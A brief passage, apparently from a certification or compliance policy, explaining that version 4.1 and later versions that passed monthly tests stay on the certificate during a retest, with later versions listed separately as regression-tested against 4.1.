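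While a retest is under way, version 4.1 and any later versions that passed the monthly test can remain on the certificate, and customers can keep using them. The register should list those later versions separately as "regression-tested against 4.1", since only version 4.1 has passed the full test.
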